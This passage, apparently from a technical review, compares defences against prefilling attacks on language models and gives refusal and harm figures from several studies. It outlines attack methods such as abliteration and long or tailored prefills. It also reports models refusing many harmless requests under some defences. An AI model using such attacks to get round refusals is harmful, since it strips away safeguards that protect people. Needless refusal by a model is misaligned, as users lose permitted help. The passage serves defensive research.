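With 500 prefilled tokens, the ordinary Gemma-2-9B refused at most 1.3% of requests on each of four benchmarks, while a version given Qi and colleagues' kind of training refused between 47% and 61%. The training still had an effect well beyond 100 tokens, but the model failed to refuse roughly half the requests. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this training only moves the point of failure further into the reply, and that attackers can respond with longer prefills.

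The protection also wore off easily. Just 50 steps of further training on harmless instructions cut the retrained Gemma model's refusal rate at 100 prefilled tokens from 90% to 10%. A company that lets customers fine-tune its models would therefore have to retest each customer's version, even if the customer's data were harmless.

Zhang and colleagues say that this kind of training often makes models refuse harmless requests, but their results are mixed. They report more needless refusals from Llama-2, but the retrained Gemma model refused 12.8% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a set full of alarming words, compared with 14.0% for the ordinary model.

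### Training on many different openings

*INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, November 2026), a paper from J.P. Morgan Chase, presents a newer training method and tests whether the protection carries over to wording that the model hasn't seen. The method is mainly a defense for open-weight models against abliteration, an edit to a model's parameters that removes its tendency to refuse. The attacker compares the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests, finds the direction in which they differ, and deletes it. INSEP trains the model so that the two groups of activations overlap along that direction, which leaves the attacker with little to find.

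INSEP also includes a version of Qi and colleagues' prefill training. At every step, the software puts a compliant opening, drawn at random from a pool of 86, in front of each refusal. The researchers then tested with short openings that weren't in the pool, so the test covers new wording but not long prefills.

Brugere and colleagues used a classifier to score how far each reply complied with a harmful request, from 0 to 1, and don't report refusal rates. Across eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, their method lowered the average score under prefill from 0.339 to 0.036. On Qwen2.5-7B the score fell from about 0.10 to 0.02. A version trained without the prefill examples scored 0.06, so part of the reduction came from the rest of the method.

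The same study shows why a low harm score isn't enough. When the researchers removed the part of the training that preserves ordinary answers, Qwen2.5-7B's harm score under prefill fell further, to 0.01, but the model refused 29% of harmless requests and only 59% of its replies were coherent. A rival method, LAT, had the lowest average harm score under prefill, 0.003, but the smallest Llama model trained with it refused 86% of harmless prompts. With the full INSEP training, Qwen2.5-7B's refusals of harmless requests rose only from 5.1% to 6.4%, and its score on a general knowledge test didn't change.

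INSEP gives little protection if someone retrains the model on harmful data. After 100 steps of such training, a small Llama model with INSEP had a harm score of 0.717, compared with 0.727 for the unprotected model.

### Letting the model take back what it wrote

Another approach lets the model undo its reply. In 2024, Yiming Zhang and others proposed resetting, which trains the model to produce a special token that discards everything written so far, and then start again. Sel, Li and colleagues (2025) object in *BSAFE* that this wastes good work, for example when a model has written pages of useful code and then one offensive comment.

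Their alternative, backtracking, lets the model replace only the problematic passage. Suppose a customer asks what makes a good leader, and the prefilled answer starts sensibly but then begins a sexist remark. The model repeats the offending passage between two special tokens, which mark it for editing, then writes a replacement and continues from there. The method relies on the provider to stop customers from typing these tokens.

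Sel and colleagues trained models on 128,000 questions and answers that a larger Gemma model generated. The answers contained harmful passages and corrections at various points. The researchers then tested four small Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, and counted an attack as successful if Gemini 2.0 judged that the reply gave any harmful information, even if the model being tested then refused.

| Test | Ordinary chat models | With backtracking |
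|---|---|---|
| 100 answers that start well and then turn harmful | 52–69% | 6–9% |
| Harmful HEx-PHI answers | 61–77% | 5–6% |

Scores on two sets of maths problems changed by at most half a point. On the first test, Gemma 2 9B gave harmful continuations to 52% of the prefills normally, 45% with resetting and 9% with backtracking. That comparison is hard to interpret because Sel and colleagues at one point credit the resetting method to Qi and colleagues, so they may have tested Qi's training on begun replies instead. They also don't state how many tokens the prefills contained.

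Backtracking is hard to use on a hosted API because many applications show a reply to the user as the model writes it, and the model can't take back text that the customer has already received. The provider would have to hold back part of each reply until the model had a chance to correct it, which would make every customer wait.

The method has a useful option for vetted access. Sel and colleagues suggest separate special tokens for each safety policy, so that a provider could make one kind of correction less likely for a customer such as a medical researcher without changing the others.

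### Checking the reply while the model writes it

The main proposal in Any-Depth Alignment requires no retraining. Chat models learn to refuse immediately after the marker that opens an assistant turn. Zhang and colleagues found that inserting this marker again in the middle of a harmful reply often produces a refusal there too.

Their "rethinking" method uses this as a check:

1. At regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, the server makes a temporary copy of the conversation so far.
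2. It adds the assistant marker to the end of the copy, and the model writes up to 20 tokens.
3. If those tokens contain a refusal, the server stops the real reply. If not, it deletes the copy and the reply continues.

With 500 prefilled tokens, this raised Gemma-2-9B's refusal rate from near zero to between 79% and 94%, depending on the benchmark. It worked less well on a small DeepSeek reasoning model that had little training to refuse.

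Their other method skips the extra tokens. The server inserts the marker, and a probe like the one Kwon used reads the model's activations at that point. On the open-weight models, which included gpt-oss and the DeepSeek model, it stopped nearly 100% of harmful replies at every length up to 2,500 tokens. The researchers trained the probe on conversations that were not in the tests. After 1,000 steps of harmless fine-tuning, it still caught more than 99% of harmful replies with 100 prefilled tokens.

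The probe runs quickly because the model has already done most of the computing. Each check took about 25 milliseconds, even on a 10,000-token reply, while a separate classifier with 8 billion parameters took nearly 500. The probe is in practice a safety classifier that uses the model's own activations, much like the probes in Anthropic's 2026 system, so it supports offering prefill behind classifiers more than it supports deeper training.

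### Restoring a refusal signal that fades

In *J-Anchor*, also from November 2026, Yang, Zhao and Li tracked two signals in the model's activations, one linked to refusing and one to harmfulness. Both weakened as a harmful prefill went on. By the end, the refusal signal had dropped to its level on harmless requests, while the harmfulness signal stayed above that level. Kwon had shown that the model's representation of harm survives at the end of the request, and Yang and colleagues found that it also partly survives inside the prefilled reply.

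J-Anchor measures both signals at the assistant marker, before the prefill can affect them, and uses the result as a target for the rest of the reply. In simplified form:

target = ρ × the larger of the two signals at the marker

correction = target − current refusal signal, if that is positive

The signals are measured in standard deviations above the average for harmless requests, and ρ sets the strength. Suppose the refusal signal is 2.0 at the marker, the harmfulness signal is 1.5, and ρ is 3, the researchers' setting for Llama 3.1 8B. The target is 6.0. If the refusal signal has fallen to 1.2 after eight prefilled tokens, the software adds 4.8. Once the model is writing its own text, the software corrects the signal only when it drops below its original 2.0. If both signals are weak at the marker, J-Anchor does nothing, which protects most harmless requests.

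Yang and colleagues tested four small open-weight models with one fixed opening and with prefills of 500 tokens. A classifier judged whether each continuation carried out the harmful request. These are the success rates on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests:

| Model | Fixed opening: none / J-Anchor | 500 tokens: none / J-Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.2% / 1.0% | 90.4% / 0.3% |
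| Gemma 4 E4B | 82.7% / 0.0% | 92.3% / 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 77.3% / 0.3% | 91.7% / 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.7% / 3.8% | 90.7% / 11.5% |

The researchers also pushed the activations in random directions to check whether any disturbance would have the same effect. On the Llama and Qwen models, 35% to 81% of the attacks still succeeded. On Gemma 4, only 0.3% did, so the random pushes worked almost as well as J-Anchor, and the result for that model doesn't show that restoring refusal is what stopped the attacks.

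Whether J-Anchor acts depends only on the request, so it would probably do nothing in a case like the leadership question, where the request is harmless and only the prefilled answer turns offensive. A check that examines the reply, such as Zhang and colleagues' probe, has a better chance of working there.

### Harmless requests and the choice of judge

Yang and colleagues ran both Any-Depth Alignment methods on the same models, and their results for harmless requests are much less favourable than Zhang and colleagues' own. Zhang's team reported that the probe wrongly stopped only 0.4% of XSTest prompts on Gemma-2-9B. Yang's team had two judge models, WildGuard and DeepSeek-Flash, decide whether each reply to an XSTest prompt was a refusal. Each cell gives the refusal rates from the two judges in that order.

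| Model | No defence | Rethinking | Probe | J-Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.6% / 6.8% | 40.8% / 11.6% | 8.4% / 6.8% | 7.6% / 7.2% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 12.0% / 9.2% | 37.6% / 18.8% | 60.4% / 12.8% | 16.0% / 15.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 6.0% / 4.4% | 48.0% / 20.4% | 40.8% / 4.8% | 6.4% / 6.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.0% / 2.8% | 25.6% / 12.4% | 21.2% / 3.2% | 5.6% / 5.2% |

The probe looks very bad on three of the four models when WildGuard judges the replies, but when DeepSeek-Flash judges them, it refuses fewer harmless requests than J-Anchor on all four. Which method looks better depends on the judge, so a provider would need people to read a sample of the replies before choosing a method.

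The setup also explains some of the gap. Yang's team checked every 25 tokens, which gives more chances for a false alarm, and used a longer list of refusal phrases for the rethinking method on harmless requests than on harmful ones. But the probe does seem to have hurt some models' performance. Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on 100 competition maths problems fell from 92% to 80% with the probe, compared with 90% with J-Anchor.

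### Putting the lesson in the prompt

A developer who can't retrain a model can still try to defend it by putting examples in the prompt. Xue, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this on nine open-weight models with six-token prefills in *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning*. Examples of plain refusals did little to prevent harmful answers. On AdvBench, a judge model rated Vicuna-7B's answers harmful for 92.5% of requests without the examples and 93.7% with them.

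Examples that began to comply and then changed course with a word such as "however" worked much better, bringing the same model down to 15.0%. Falcon-7B fell from 86.7% to 0.2%, but Mistral-7B fell only from 95.4% to 63.1%.

The method has serious drawbacks. On SorryBench, a broader set of harmful requests, the rate for Vicuna-7B fell only from 68.2% to 62.9%. When Xue and colleagues combined the prefill with other jailbreaks, the rate for the protected Vicuna model rose from 10% to between 72% and 78%. The examples also made most of the models refuse many more harmless requests, and larger models were no better in this respect. A developer can add such examples to protect an app from its own users, but they don't protect a provider from a customer who writes the whole prompt.

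### How far the tests reach

| Method | Models | Prefill lengths | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on begun replies (Qi and colleagues) | Llama-2-7B; Gemma-2-9B in the later retest | 5 to 40 tokens; up to 500 or more in the retest | No |
| INSEP | Eight, 1 to 14 billion parameters | Short openings with new wording | Not tested separately |
| Backtracking | Four small models | Not stated | No |
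| Any-Depth Alignment | Open-weight models from several companies, and Claude Sonnet 4 | Up to 2,500 tokens; 500 for Claude | Yes, including gpt-oss |
| J-Anchor | Four small models | One fixed opening, and 500 tokens | Switched off on the Qwen models |
| Examples in the prompt | Nine open-weight models | 6 tokens | No |

Claude Sonnet 4 is the only leading commercial model among these. On AdvBench, it refused fewer than 25% of requests after a 100-token prefill, and the rethinking method raised this to more than 95%, even with a 500-token prefill. Zhang and colleagues describe Sonnet 4 as having strong deep alignment, so its low refusal rate suggests that a developer's training may not hold against a fairly short prefill. The test almost certainly ran without extended thinking, since Anthropic's prefill didn't work with it.

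However, the Claude figure probably overstates the model's harmful help, because it is based on missing refusal phrases rather than harmful content. When Xue and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B under prefill, 73.1% of replies had no refusal phrase but only 22.9% had harmful content. Do's scanner, which looked for successful attacks, also found far fewer on Sonnet 4.

A provider with a model like these could reasonably conclude that training will stop most attacks that use short prefills. It would have much less reason to rely on training against prefills of several hundred tokens, so it could limit the length it accepts. A limit of, say, 20 tokens would still allow an opening brace or a label, but it would stop customers from resuming a long interrupted reply, the use that has no good replacement.

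All these rates come from prefills the researchers fixed in advance. An attacker who adapts to the defence may do much better, as Struppek and colleagues did with a prefill tailored to gpt-oss-120b.

### What it does to harmless prefills

Training a model to depart from harmful opening words may also make it continue harmless ones less faithfully. The tests of harmless requests described above, by Zhang, Yang, Brugere and their colleagues, did not use prefills, so they show whether a model still answers normal questions but not whether it still continues a customer's prefill faithfully.

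Qi and colleagues' training does offer some protection here. Its harmless half trains the model to predict every token of its own earlier answers from the tokens before it, so the model still practises continuing a harmless reply. But those model-written answers don't look much like a customer's prefill, which may be a bare brace, a line in a character's voice or half a word.

The closest available measurement is Wang and colleagues' preference test, in which Claude Opus 4.5 went back to its own choice after about one in five prefilled replies. Someone worried about misuse might find that encouraging, but it also means that prefills often fail for a novelist who wants a character to prefer the city to the countryside. The study doesn't show whether safety training caused these reversals.

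A model that refuses partway through a reply can also break software. If a shop prefills a JSON record up to the product name and the model then refuses, the refusal ends up in the name field. A provider that kept prefill would need to mark refusals so that software could detect them, as Anthropic does with structured outputs.

The conflict is greatest for developers who use prefill to get past mistaken refusals. The medical app in the earlier example had 50 mistaken refusals and 10 correct ones a day. If its developer switched from Model A to Model C, which returns to refusing 90% of the time despite the prefill, the app would answer only one of the 10 harmful questions, but also only five of the 50 harmless ones. Prefill would then lose most of its value.

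Deeper training would help this developer only if the model were better at telling harmful questions from harmless ones partway through a reply than at the start. If it switched to refusing on 90% of the harmful questions and 30% of the harmless ones, the app would answer 35 of the 50 harmless questions and still only one of the 10 harmful ones. Zhang and colleagues found that harmful and harmless replies become easier to separate as they get longer, which gives some reason to hope for this. But a developer whose harmless questions look harmful throughout, such as a fraud team asking for a scam email, wouldn't gain much.

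### Whether any provider has brought prefill back

It is unclear whether any provider has restored prefill because its training improved. Anthropic, which tests its own models for this weakness, removed prefill with Opus 4.6 and didn't mention resistance to prefills when explaining why. OpenAI would have the most obvious reason to start offering prefill, since its staff member's only objection in 2024 was the effect on safety training.
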